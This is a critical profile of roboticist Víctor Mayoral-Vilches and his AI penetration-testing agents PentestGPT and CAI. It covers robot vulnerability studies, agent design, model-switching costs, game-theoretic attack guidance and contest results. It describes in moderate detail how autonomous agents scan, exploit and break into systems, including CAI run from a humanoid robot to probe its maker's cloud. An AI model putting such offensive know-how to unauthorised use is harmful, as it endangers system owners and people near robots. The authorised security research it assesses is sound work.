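# Víctor Mayoral-Vilches on AI agents for attacking and defending computer systems

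## From building robots to testing their security

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches is a roboticist who builds AI systems that look for ways to break into computers and robots. He founded Alias Robotics, a robot-security company in the Basque city of Vitoria-Gasteiz, and co-wrote PentestGPT, an early tool that uses a language model to guide a person through a penetration test. Since 2025 he has led work on CAI (Cybersecurity AI), an open-source framework that anyone can use to run their own hacking agents.

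His work matters to the debate on AI and hacking because he writes the tools himself, publishes much of the code, runs it against commercial products and argues in print about the implications. The main questions in that debate are how much skill an attacker still needs once a language model can supply it, and whether defenders gain as much as attackers do. His papers offer concrete evidence on both, but a major drawback is that most of it comes from his own company, which sells security products built on the same technology.

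A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, which can also write code and choose actions. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it acts, reads the result and acts again. A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, is a hacking competition in which teams score by finding hidden strings called flags. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders who report security flaws.

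Mayoral-Vilches built robots before he turned to security. He and his brother David started Erle Robotics, a maker of robots and drones, at the end of 2012, according to LinuxAdictos' *Interview with Victor Mayoral Vilches, co-founder of Erle Robotics*. He took degrees in electrical engineering and computer science at the same time. In 2014 he joined the group that began ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, as he recalls in his doctoral thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025). ROS is open-source software that carries messages between a robot's sensors, processors and motors. According to his speaker profile, Sessionize's *Víctor Mayoral Vilches*, ROS 2 is in 95% of the world's commercial robots. The thesis cites a lower forecast, that 55% of commercial robots shipped in 2024 would contain some ROS software.

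Acutronic Robotics bought Erle in 2016, for €4 million according to CompassList's *Victor Mayoral Vilches*. Mayoral-Vilches later worked as a systems architect at the chip maker Xilinx and left to start Acceleration Robotics, which designs processors for robots, according to I-Connect007's *Researchers to Present Findings on Democratizing Hardware Acceleration in Robotics*. He turned to security in 2018. His own profile lists him as founder of Alias Robotics, while The Org's *David Mayoral-Vilches* names his brother David as founder and chief executive and mentions an investment by Telefónica. Most likely, the brothers founded it together. In 2020 he formally began a doctorate at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria under Stefan Rass, a mathematician who works on security and game theory, and the software engineer Martin Pinzger. He submitted the thesis in 2025.

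### Early products

The company's first products gave robot security testers resources that testers of ordinary computers already had. The InfoconDB page *Víctor Mayoral-Vilches* lists four of these products under his name. The Robot Vulnerability Database is a catalogue of known flaws in robots and their parts. Aztarna is a footprinting tool that finds and identifies robots on a network, so a tester can see which machines an outsider could reach.

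The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System grades flaws by severity. Most of the security industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily someone can exploit it and how it affects a system's secrecy, integrity and availability. Those criteria suit an office server, but on a robot the same loss of integrity may mean a wrong entry in a log or an arm swinging into a worker. The base score in CVSS version 3.1 has no measure of injury, so the robot version adds physical safety to the calculation.

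The fourth, Akerbeltz, was a demonstration of ransomware, malicious software that locks a machine until the owner pays. The company's researchers built it in 2020 to target collaborative robots, the industrial arms that work beside people, and it encrypted and locked arms from Universal Robots. In the thesis, Mayoral-Vilches calls it the first ransomware aimed at such machines and says one purpose of attacks like this is to raise awareness of manufacturers' poor practices.

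The Robot Immune System is a defensive program that runs inside a robot. It watches the robot's communications for anomalies, blocks intrusions and encrypts data, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. The European Innovation Council contributed €2,499,875 of the project's €3,571,250 budget. The same grant helped pay for CAI and for much of the robot research described below.

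### The argument of the thesis

The thesis, subtitled "Cyber-protecting robots by hacking-them-first with Game Theory and Machine Learning", begins its argument with the complexity of robots. A robot is a network of networks, in which many programs pass data among sensors, processors and motors, and an intruder could start an attack at any link. It is hard to be sure that such a system has no exploitable flaws left, and because both the system and the threats keep changing, a single inspection at the factory provides little assurance.

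Mayoral-Vilches also claims that robot makers and standards bodies attend to safety, which he defines as protecting the surroundings from the robot, and neglect security, which is protecting the robot from its surroundings, leaving buyers with the burden of security. From these premises he draws his first hypothesis, that an offensive approach will deal with the complexity of robots more effectively than a defensive one. A defender has to guess which of many entrances matter, while a tester who gets in knows of at least one and has learned something about how intruders work.

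Manual testing is slow and needs people who understand both robots and hacking, and Mayoral-Vilches expects the layered complexity of robots to make it unworkable in most installations. His second hypothesis is that an autonomous system using machine learning and game theory could do the testing at scale. Game theory, the mathematics of making choices against an opponent, would identify the part of the robot that an attacker is most likely to target. A language model would then guide the attack, and PentestGPT was the prototype.

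The second hypothesis follows fairly easily from the first, but the first has a gap. An attack reveals a robot's flaws, but the robot becomes safer only when somebody repairs them. If makers neglect security as badly as Mayoral-Vilches maintains, finding flaws faster could help intruders more than owners. He wrote his preface in English and Spanish, and both versions give the aim of the doctorate as an AI that can hack robots better than any human. Only the Spanish version adds that the flaws would then be fixed before the first attacks appear. He writes in both that he has largely met the aim, though the thesis presents PentestGPT as a glimpse of autonomous operation and not as a finished system.

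### The Unitree G1

In September 2025 he applied the method to a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, a Chinese-made machine with a depth camera, microphones and a laser scanner. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes how he took it apart and traced what its software did. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) gives a shorter account that also draws on independent work by Makris and Finisterre. He told IEEE Spectrum (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025) that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get, which also means that many people own one.

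Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre discovered the most serious flaw, which let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of a G1, or of several related models, through the feature that connects a new robot to Wi-Fi. They warned that one infected robot could infect others nearby. The robot's configuration files had two layers of encryption. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues broke the outer layer, which used the same key for every unit, and part of the inner one. Even so, they rated the G1's security as the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. In comparing it with the industry average, they credited it with having no hardcoded secrets, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that keys were shared across the whole fleet.

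The privacy claim drew more attention, and here the evidence is thinner than the headlines. On 9 September 2025 the team recorded ten minutes of the data that the robot was sending out. Every 300 seconds it sent a report to remote servers, which they place in China. The reports contained:

- battery condition;
- the robot's orientation, and the torque and temperature of its joints;
- which software services were on;
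- processor, memory and storage use.

Ten minutes is enough for two or three such reports. Sound, video and laser maps were also moving around the robot's internal network, where a program could pick them up, but the team could not confirm that any of this left the robot. The short paper acknowledges this uncertainty in its case study, but the abstract of the long report omits it and lists audio, visual and spatial data as transmitted.

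The reports were about 4.6 kilobytes, or some 120 bits a second over five minutes, but the team measured roughly a million bits a second on the main connection. The paper does not explain the difference. Either the higher figure was a momentary peak or the connection carried much more data than the team decoded.

For the second half of the study, they installed CAI on the robot's own processor and had it examine the maker's cloud services from inside. The agent listed the live connections, tried and failed to log in anonymously, prepared a login with the robot's own credentials, and drew up a table of possible routes of attack. The researchers stopped it there for ethical reasons. They showed that a humanoid can host a hacking agent and that the robot's trusted link to its maker gives the agent a useful view of the maker's services, but they did not demonstrate a break-in. They also warn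 of a mobile weapon that spreads through a building's isolated networks. They infer this from the robot's legs, sensors and connections, and the worry is reasonable, but they did not test it.

Unitree replied on 29 September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports the reply more fully. According to Unitree, the robots work offline by default, but once an owner authorises a connection, they may send their serial number and health status to servers in Singapore or in the owner's country. The company denied collecting private or sensitive data without permission. Both sides say that a connected robot sends out status data, but they disagree about where it goes and whether the owner has consented.

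Alias Robotics then checked the robot's updated firmware, its built-in software. In *Insecure Humanoids*, the company reports that it found only minor fixes, with critical flaws still open and data still flowing to China. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take full control of the G1's EDU version. The Hacker News could find no confirmed release that repairs them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). An Olivier Laflamme also co-wrote Alias Robotics' consumer-robot study, so the disclosure may not be fully independent confirmation. The public evidence on the data flows rests mainly on the two 2025 papers, and nobody has replicated it at scale, according to *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a review from the Czech university institute CIIRC. Humanoid.guide likewise knew of no independent audit that settles the dispute (*Unitree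 exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*, 2026).

### Three consumer robots

In the G1 study, CAI ran on the robot but was not the main tool for investigating it. In March 2026, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) reported 38 flaws in three consumer products, this time using CAI as the main tool.

| Product | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
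|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow, a robot lawnmower | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton for walking | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 17 |

Most of the serious flaws are basic: missing passwords, or one password for every unit. The team found that someone who got into one lawnmower could reach 267 others over the internet. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner both accepted motor commands from strangers nearby. The researchers reason that an intruder could cut the window cleaner's suction while it hangs on the glass.

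The total calls for some caution. Two of the exoskeleton flaws come from reading code, without a working test to confirm them. One window-cleaner flaw is a guess based on a chip's usual factory settings, another appeared only once, and two are privacy failings with no numerical score. The authors also graded severity themselves, using ordinary CVSS rather than the company's robot scale, and the earlier problem with CVSS reappears. Leaked credentials for the exoskeleton maker's support mailbox score 9.7 out of 10, higher than the 8.0 for a suspected fault that might invert a motor setting.

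According to the abstract, CAI found all 38 flaws "in an automated manner", but the method section describes a human in the loop, meaning a person who can steer, approve or stop what the system does. CAI started with only the product's name and searched for ways in, while operators guided the assessment and stepped in when tests reached the makers' cloud systems. The paper describes the exoskeleton's flaws as found with CAI's support. It does not record which findings followed from a human suggestion, so readers cannot tell how much of the work CAI did.

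The figures for speed are no firmer. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI took about seven hours for all three robots, against an estimated 33 hours for human experts, but say these are not controlled measurements. Thirty-three hours is also far less than the "months" of specialist work in their abstract. The only human result they report comes from an outside team, which examined the exoskeleton in about five hours and had similar findings. Robots this poorly protected are an easy test for any tool, and human testers elsewhere have been quick too. Xiao Xuangan of the security firm Darknavy told Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, that his team took over a four-legged robot from Deep Robotics in an hour.

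The paper's largest claim is that anyone with a good AI tool can now do what once took a robotics specialist. That may be true, but the study included no novices. The paper's authors are mostly security professionals, and a fair test would give CAI to people outside that profession.

CORDIS presents the Robot Immune System as a program that learns and adapts to unknown attacks, but in their 2026 paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call its approach "static, rule-based" and unfit for attackers who use AI. They want defensive AI agents that learn a robot's normal behaviour, write and install repairs by themselves, and share warnings across a fleet. They did not build any of these agents for the study. An agent that rewrites an exoskeleton's software while somebody is wearing it would first need a lot of safety testing.

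The thesis depends on repair, and repair went badly. The team tried to contact all three makers before publication. Hypershell answered that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The paper mentions no reply from Hookii or HOBOT, and no fix from any of the three. The team also decided not to request CVE identifiers, the reference numbers in the main public catalogue of security flaws, because they think the catalogue does more for researchers' credentials than for repairs. They have a point about the backlog, since by the figure they cite, 93.4% of new entries in the US government's database sat unanalysed for months in 2024. But owners cannot repair these machines themselves, and a catalogue entry is one of the few ways they, or whoever runs their network, might learn of a flaw.

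## How PentestGPT and CAI work

*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described the first version of the tool, which still relied on a person to carry out its advice. Deng and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. Six of the paper's ten authors worked in Singapore. Gelei Deng is listed first and Mayoral-Vilches third. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026), a later overview of his work, credits him as "principal scientific lead" of PentestGPT. The order of names does not establish who did what, but PentestGPT was a joint academic project, not an Alias Robotics product.

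The team first tested what language models could already do. They took 13 deliberately vulnerable machines from the training sites HackTheBox and VulnHub and split the known solutions into 182 steps. Then they asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard to break in. The models could only produce text, so professional testers typed in the suggested commands and reported the results. The testers had to follow the model's suggestions even when they could see that they were wrong.

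GPT-4 completed 95 of the 182 steps but only five of the 13 machines. The models were good at running a standard tool, reading its output and spotting a common flaw, but bad at maintaining a coherent plan. The most common cause of failure was losing track of earlier results, which the team recorded 74 times over 195 trials. This happened because a long test produces more text than these models could take in at once. The models also focused too much on whatever had come up last. When they got stuck on one service, they kept working on it, whereas an experienced tester would try another.

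### Three modules and a task tree

PentestGPT splits the work among three modules, which hold separate conversations with the model. The reasoning module keeps the overall plan. The generation module turns one task at a time into exact instructions, and starts a new conversation for each task so that the details do not crowd out the plan. The parsing module shortens web pages, code and the output of security tools, which can run to thousands of words.

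The plan is a task tree. Formally, it is a pair (N, A), where N is a set of nodes arranged as a tree and A assigns each node its attributes, such as whether a task is finished. The root represents the whole test. The model reads and writes the tree as an indented list.

Suppose the only open task in the tree for an office server is to find out which services are running. The generation module writes the instructions, the tester carries them out, and the parsing module shortens the output to one line: the server runs a website and a file store. The reasoning module marks the task as done and adds one task to examine the website and another to examine the file store. It then checks that only the leaves, the lowest tasks in the tree, have changed. If the update had also removed a finished branch, the model would have to redo it. Finally, the reasoning module picks the more promising open task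 and sends it to the generation module.

This helped on one of the practice machines, where breaking in required combining weaknesses in the file service and the website. GPT-4 on its own found the weakness in the file service but never connected it to the website. PentestGPT moved between the two and found that both showed the same files.

### What the 228.6% gain compares

In the abstract, Deng and colleagues report that PentestGPT completed 228.6% more steps than GPT-3.5. The comparison is lopsided, because PentestGPT was running on GPT-4:

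| Model | Steps completed without PentestGPT | Steps completed with PentestGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 42 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | 87 | 138 |

The 228.6% gain is the rise from 42 steps with plain GPT-3.5 to 138 with PentestGPT using GPT-4, so it reflects both a better method and a better model. PentestGPT's gain over the plain model is 58.6% when both use GPT-4 and 19% when both use GPT-3.5. The 58.6% is a little uncertain because the team's earlier count for plain GPT-4 was 95 steps, not 87. All these models are long out of date, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

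Tests with modules removed give better evidence for the design. PentestGPT on GPT-4 still completed 115 steps without the parsing module, but only 74 without the reasoning module and its tree, which is fewer than GPT-4 completed alone.

The tree did not improve the model's hacking skill, though, and PentestGPT failed on both of the hardest machines. On ten newer HackTheBox machines, it succeeded in 17 of 50 attempts and broke into five of the machines at least once. The model fees came to $131.50. It also solved nine of 21 puzzles from picoMini, a contest that Carnegie Mellon University helped organise, which put it 24th among 248 teams. The researchers gave it five tries at each puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any try succeeded.

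It is unclear how much the person using PentestGPT contributed. Ordinary users can ignore bad advice, which the testers in the first experiment had to follow. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) cites a demonstration by one of PentestGPT's authors in which the person worked out, without the model's help, that a firewall was making a tool fail.

By January 2026, version 1.0 of PentestGPT could carry out tests without a person typing its commands, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026) describes a default mode that surveys the target, exploits it and writes up the steps without human involvement. The three modules and the task tree remain in a separate legacy mode.

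### Following a job through CAI

In *CAI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues describe a system that types commands itself instead of leaving that to the user. They built it from six parts: agents, tools, handoffs, patterns, turns and a human in the loop. They demonstrated it on a MiR-100, a mobile robot used in factories and hospitals.

Suppose a factory authorises a security test of the robots on its network. An engineer types the request into CAI in ordinary language and chooses the red-team pattern, which is for attack. A pattern sets out which agents take part and how they work together. CAI also has a bug-bounty pattern for finding flaws in websites and a blue-team pattern for defence.

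The red-team agent has instructions for that role. It needs a tool to look for robots. A tool is a program that acts outside the model, and CAI's tools can run commands, search the web, edit code and open secure connections. An interaction is one round of reasoning and action. A turn is a series of interactions that ends when the agent has nothing more to do or a person steps in.

In the demonstration, CAI found the robot, got in with its factory password and identified software with known flaws. It then searched the robot's records and discovered that someone had switched off the zones in which the robot makes a protective stop. Breaking in and investigating a break-in require different skills, and a handoff lets one agent pass control to another that specialises in the next task.

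The engineer can interrupt at any time, correct the agents and let them continue. At the end, the engineer has a list of findings to report and can check it against a log of what each agent did. Alias Robotics' *Architecture*, part of CAI's documentation, now lists this logging and guardrails, which are automatic checks on the agents, as separate components.

The main change from the original PentestGPT is in who does the work:

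| Job | PentestGPT, 2023 | CAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the test | Model | Agent |
| Scan for weaknesses | Person, on the model's advice | Agent |
| Exploit them | Person, on the model's advice | Agent |
| Apply countermeasures | Person | Agent |
| Correct mistakes | Person | Agent, or a person who interrupts |

The first four rows follow the researchers' own classification, and the fourth is the least well supported. Of their two worked examples, the robot one ends in a diagnosis and the practice server one ends in a break-in, and neither includes a repair. The researchers also classify CAI as fully automated, but elsewhere in the same paper they call fully autonomous systems "premature" and human oversight a cornerstone of the design. They found that timely human help raised success rates, especially in cryptography and in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program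 does without its source code. The 2026 overview instead describes human oversight as "optional".

### Switching between models

Running an agent all day is expensive. In CAI, the average call sends the model about 14,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gets back only 125. In a December 2025 paper on hacking contests, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues described a way to reduce the cost. CAI runs on alias1, the company's own security model, and uses a costlier one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, when two measures of uncertainty change.

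One measure is perplexity, which comes from the probabilities that alias1 gave to the tokens it produced. If every probability was 1, perplexity is 1, and lower probabilities push it up. CAI rescales the result to run from 0 to 1; call this H₁. For the other measure, alias1 estimates its confidence in its solution, c, and CAI computes the entropy of that estimate:

H₂ = −c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c)

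Entropy peaks when c is one half and falls to zero at both ends. A model that is certain its solution is wrong therefore scores the same as one that is certain it is right, which seems a poor basis for deciding when to get help. CAI then combines the two measures:

E = 1 / (0.7/H₁ + 0.3/H₂)

This kind of average stays close to the lower value, so E is high only when both measures are. For example, if H₁ is 0.1 and H₂ is 0.6, E is 0.13.

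The researchers give three conflicting rules for when CAI calls the paid model. In the main text, it does so when E rises above a threshold. In a chart caption, it does so when E falls below the threshold, and in another passage, only when both measures "remain low". CAI probably follows the rule in the main text, since the chart shows it switching as perplexity jumps, but anyone rebuilding the system from the paper would have to guess.

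After switching to the paid model, CAI uses it for a set number of calls and then goes back to alias1. With that number set at two, the researchers put the cost of a billion tokens, roughly a month of continuous work by one agent, at $119 instead of $5,940. The lower figure is 2% of the higher one because 2% of calls go to Claude and the other 98% cost nothing.

Each step of that calculation is open to question. At the prices and average call size in the paper, a billion tokens from Claude should cost about $5,180, not $5,940. The 2% holds only if CAI switches once in every hundred calls. Most importantly, the calculation counts alias1 as free, leaving out the flat fee that subscribers pay for unlimited use. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues price alias1 at €5 per million tokens in their January 2026 paper. At that rate, alias1's 98% of the tokens would cost €4,900, and most of the saving would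 disappear. A heavy user with a subscription may well save a lot, but mainly because Alias Robotics charges a flat fee for its own model.

### Generative Cut-the-Rope

The January 2026 paper adds game theory to CAI to help its agents choose among possible attacks or defences. It builds on Cut-the-Rope, a game that Stefan Rass, Mayoral-Vilches's doctoral supervisor, published with Sandra König and Emmanouil Panaousis in 2019.

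In the game, an intruder is already inside a system and is moving along a route towards a target. The defender does not know where the intruder is and can inspect one point at a time, but never the target. An inspection that finds the intruder cuts the route, and the intruder has to start again. Between inspections, the intruder takes a random number of steps, two on average.

The defender's payoff is the probability of catching the intruder, calculated by multiplying the chance of inspecting each point by the chance that the intruder is there, then adding up the results. The attacker's payoff is one minus that probability, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. For the defender, this means spreading inspections so that the attacker's best option is as bad as possible.

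Experts drew the map of routes by hand in the original game, but in the generative version a language model reads CAI's logs and draws an attack graph. The points on the graph are stages of an attack, and the lines show which stage can lead to which. The program scores each line by effort, measured by the messages, tokens and money the agent used to reach the next vulnerable point, and computes the equilibrium in under five milliseconds. Then alias1 summarizes the likely routes, weak points and tactics, and CAI adds the summary to the agent's standing instructions. The cycle repeats after about 80 tool uses.

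The researchers illustrate this with a small graph in which two main routes lead from one entrance to full control of a system. One goes through a database, and the other goes through a file-upload page and then from machine to machine. At equilibrium, the defender spends 67.4% of inspections on the movement between machines and 32.6% on the database. The attacker takes the database route 67.4% of the time and the file-upload route 32.6%. The researchers put the attacker's chance of reaching the target at 3.53%.

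That last figure, 3.53%, does not fit the payoffs they define. By their formula, an attacker who starts at the entrance and takes the database route escapes inspection about 91% of the time, so the 3.53% must measure something else, presumably the chance of reaching the target in one round. Either way, it is not a real-world probability, because the scores reflect how hard the agent found each step, not how often such attacks succeed.

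To test the graphs, the researchers used logs from five bug-bounty exercises and hired two professionals to draw the same graphs by hand. The models' graphs contained 70% to 90% of the experts' points and took under a minute each, compared with 30 to 90 minutes for a person. But game theory may add little on real logs. In one exercise, all six graphs, by five models and a human, led to a single point to defend and gave the attacker no chance of success, even though CAI had found a real flaw there.

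### The trials

The researchers then ran CAI 44 times against one target in a cyber range, a closed practice network. The target had a well-known flaw from 2014, and each run lasted at most 40 minutes. Some agents got no guidance, some got a summary that a program assembled by fixed rules, and some got a summary written by alias1.

| Guidance | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
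| Summary assembled by rules | 15 | 3 | 20.0% |
| Summary written by alias1 | 14 | 6 | 42.9% |

Success was 13.3% for unguided agents and 42.9% for agents given the summary. The abstract makes the gain look smaller by starting from 20.0%, the rate for agents that already had a summary. The samples are too small to establish a gain in either case. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between two and six successes about one time in nine. For the abstract's comparison, between three and six successes, it would do so about one time in four.

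A bigger problem is that the trials cannot show whether game theory caused the improvement. Both kinds of summary used the same sort of equilibrium calculation, and the rule-based kind added only one success. Most of the gain came from having alias1 write the advice. To test whether the equilibrium matters, the researchers would also need runs in which alias1 wrote advice from the logs alone, and they did not include any.

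They also tried the method in attack-and-defence contests, in which each team attacks its rival's systems while protecting its own. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on alias1. They played against an unguided team in two challenges rated "very easy". The table shows the percentage of matches won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Who received guidance | Cowsay challenge | Pingpong challenge |
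|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33.3 won, 42.9 lost | 19.0 won, 23.8 lost |
| Defender only | 57.1 won, 28.6 lost | 25.0 won, 15.0 lost |
| Both, with separate graphs | 52.9 won, 23.5 lost | 13.6 won, 31.8 lost |
| Both, sharing one graph | 38.1 won, 33.3 lost | 52.4 won, 28.6 lost |

The abstract's claim that the shared-graph team beat unguided agents by "roughly 2:1" comes from the pingpong result, which is closer to 1.8 to 1. In cowsay, the same team barely came out ahead, and guiding only the defender worked better. The researchers report 25 matches per pairing, but the percentages fit totals of 17 to 22 matches. The pingpong result appears to be 11 wins, six losses and four ties, a small sample for ranking the teams.

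The most consistent results were that guidance helped in both challenges when only the defender had it and hurt in both when only the attacker did. The researchers suspect that guided attackers kept trying routes that were no longer open because they gave their standing instructions more weight than what was happening in the match. In the 2023 PentestGPT tests, plain language models also tended to stick to one line of attack.

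## How CAI performed against human teams and AI defenders

In the April 2025 paper that introduced CAI, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues made their main claim for the system, that it hacks 11 times faster than people at 1/156 of the cost. They compared CAI with people on 54 exercises from contests and training sites. For each exercise, they used the fastest person and the best-performing combination of language model and agent pattern. CAI could call its model at most 100 times per exercise, while the people had no limit.

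| Difficulty | CAI, total hours | Best humans, total hours | Human time divided by CAI time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 0.3 | 236.9 | 799 |
| Easy | 7.4 | 7.2 | 0.98 |
| Medium | 8.3 | 98.3 | 11.9 |
| Hard | 10.5 | 9.6 | 0.91 |
| Insane | 4.8 | 3.1 | 0.65 |
| All | 31.3 | 355.0 | 11.4 |

Two thirds of the human time went on the very easy exercises. Without them, CAI was 3.8 times as fast as the best humans, rather than 11 times. Most of the remaining lead comes from the robotics exercises, where the human total is exactly 84 hours, a round number that may be an estimate. Without those exercises as well, CAI was 1.1 times as fast. On the easy, hard and insane exercises together, it was slower than the best humans, at 0.88 times their speed.

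Some of the human times seem too long to be time spent working. For SpookyPass, a beginners' puzzle on HackTheBox, the paper lists 116 hours for the fastest person and 19 seconds for CAI. The human figure is the time until somebody first solved the puzzle, so it probably includes time when nobody was working on it.

The cost figure has the same weakness, because the researchers calculated the human cost by multiplying the hours by €45. For CAI they counted only the model fees, not the supervisor's time. Still, on the easy, hard and insane exercises, the fees came to about $65, compared with $963 for the humans. CAI was slower on those exercises but roughly 15 times cheaper, which is a more credible claim than 156 times.

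HackTheBox also offers whole machines, which take several linked steps to break into. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider these a more realistic test because people compete harder on them. Over seven days, CAI ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with occasional human help. It beat the fastest human on 15 of 18 single puzzles but on only one of 11 machines. CAI took 27 hours in total on the machines, while the humans took 16.

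CAI's loss is not a poor result, because it was compared with the fastest of a large group. It got into all 11 machines, including one rated Insane in difficulty, and reached the top 30 in Spain within the week. The researchers add that CAI could have finished in six hours by attacking all the machines at once. But the humans' 16 hours are the sum of separate records, and the record holders would have finished in about six and a quarter hours if they had also worked in parallel.

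Performance depended heavily on the choice of model. In a separate test on 23 exercises, a very simple agent solved 19 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and eight with the smallest model.

### Five contests in 2025

In 2025, CAI entered five public jeopardy-style contests, in which teams solve separate, fixed puzzles with no opponent acting against them. In their December 2025 paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues present the results as proof that AI agents have mastered the format.

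| Contest | Teams | Peak rank | Final rank | Hours CAI played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 163 | 6 | 21 | 3 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 22 | 859 | 3 |
| Dragos OT | over 1,200 | 1 | 6 | 24 |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14 | 21 | 24 |
| Neurogrid | 155 | 1 | 1 | 43 or 48 (the paper gives both) |

The team stopped CAI early in the first four contests, and CAI joined Pointer Overflow only on day 51 of 64. The final ranks therefore understate CAI's ability, at least in Cyber Apocalypse, where it had captured 30 of 77 flags after three hours and was still scoring. Its peak ranks make it look better than it was because they show only its best moment. In AI vs Humans, several AI teams captured the same 19 of 20 flags, and CAI won the AI category by reaching that total 30 minutes sooner.

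The most quoted result comes from the Dragos contest, which covers industrial control systems. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the top five human teams. CAI averaged 1,846 points an hour up to that mark, compared with 1,347 for the five teams. One team scored 491 an hour, which pulled the human average down. The fastest human team scored 1,789 an hour, so CAI's lead over it was about 3%, or ten minutes in five and a half hours. The December paper restates this result as CAI "consistently solving challenges 37% faster than elite human teams".

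CAI finished sixth. The researchers switched it off halfway through the 48 hours, but that probably made little difference, because its last success came at 20.3 hours and it had already failed on the two remaining puzzles. The top three teams each solved one of those two. The teams in fourth and fifth place solved as many puzzles as CAI, which lost points by taking every hint. People fetched the puzzles for CAI, submitted its answers and gave it some guidance.

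CAI's clearest win was at Neurogrid, a contest among AI teams, where it captured 41 of 45 flags and won $50,000. It passed 10,500 points in 64 minutes, while one rival AI team needed more than 24 hours. The December paper later gives that rival's time as the time "for human teams", and its conclusion credits CAI with a 20-fold speed advantage over humans. The contest provides no evidence of an advantage over humans, and CAI's final score was only 6% above the runner-up's.

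### A week of bug bounties

Unlike contest puzzles, which always have a solution, real websites may have no flaw worth reporting. For the April 2025 paper, the researchers gave two groups a week to use CAI to find flaws in public bug-bounty programmes. One group was made up of non-professionals, and the other of three leading Spanish bug-bounty hunters. According to the abstract, the non-professionals found significant flaws "at rates comparable to experts".

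The non-professionals reported six flaws. The platforms marked two as duplicates of earlier reports and one as informative, and rejected another. One report received an acknowledgement, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list no separate verdict for the last. The professionals reported four flaws. Three were still awaiting review and one was out of scope.

The two groups filed similar numbers of reports, with similar severity scores. Neither had a confirmed new flaw when the paper came out, so it is unknown whether they were comparable in finding flaws that anybody would pay for. The duplicates suggest that CAI can lead an amateur to a real flaw, if not a new one. But the first group also included hobbyist testers and researchers "with varying levels of experience", and nobody searched without CAI, so the trial could not measure how much the tool helped.

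### Whether puzzles still measure skill

In the December paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that jeopardy-style contests are obsolete as a measure of security skill. They argue that puzzles with fixed answers reward whoever can try the most things fastest, so a machine that never tires will win. A specialist who spends 10,000 hours on contest puzzles would win the contests, they say, but an employer would find someone more useful who spends 100 hours on them and then learns to find new kinds of flaw and design defences. They want contests to move to the attack-and-defence format, where a rival responds.

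Their own results only weakly support this conclusion. CAI finished sixth and twenty-first in contests that it supposedly dominated, and the one it won outright had no human teams. They also acknowledge that it still failed to solve a small share of puzzles. Later evidence is stronger. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) note that success rates on jeopardy-style tests rose from 6% to over 75% in twenty months, and cite a score of 93% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a widely used set of contest puzzles. A score that high leaves little room to measure how much better another model is.

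Other kinds of test left models more room to improve, at least in 2025. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 10,000 existing and new test items. Most are multiple-choice questions, and the practical part includes 117 jeopardy-style puzzles, 27 of them about robots. Leading models scored about 70% on security knowledge, 20% to 40% in attack-and-defence contests and 22% on robots. The right pairing of model and agent framework improved attack-and-defence results by up to 2.6 times.

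Sanz-Gómez and colleagues infer that knowing about security is different from being able to practise it. That is plausible, although the percentages are not directly comparable because success against a live opponent, unlike a quiz score, depends partly on the opponent's skill. The robot score is also a useful check on the 38 flaws that CAI found in consumer robots, a count that reflects the security of those products as much as CAI's ability. Models have improved since these tests, so the low scores are probably out of date.

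### Whether AI favours attackers

Many security researchers expect AI to help attackers more than defenders. An attacker needs to find only one of the many openings a defender has to close. Attackers can also fail repeatedly with little consequence, and defenders often take months to install a fix because they cannot risk breaking a system that people depend on.

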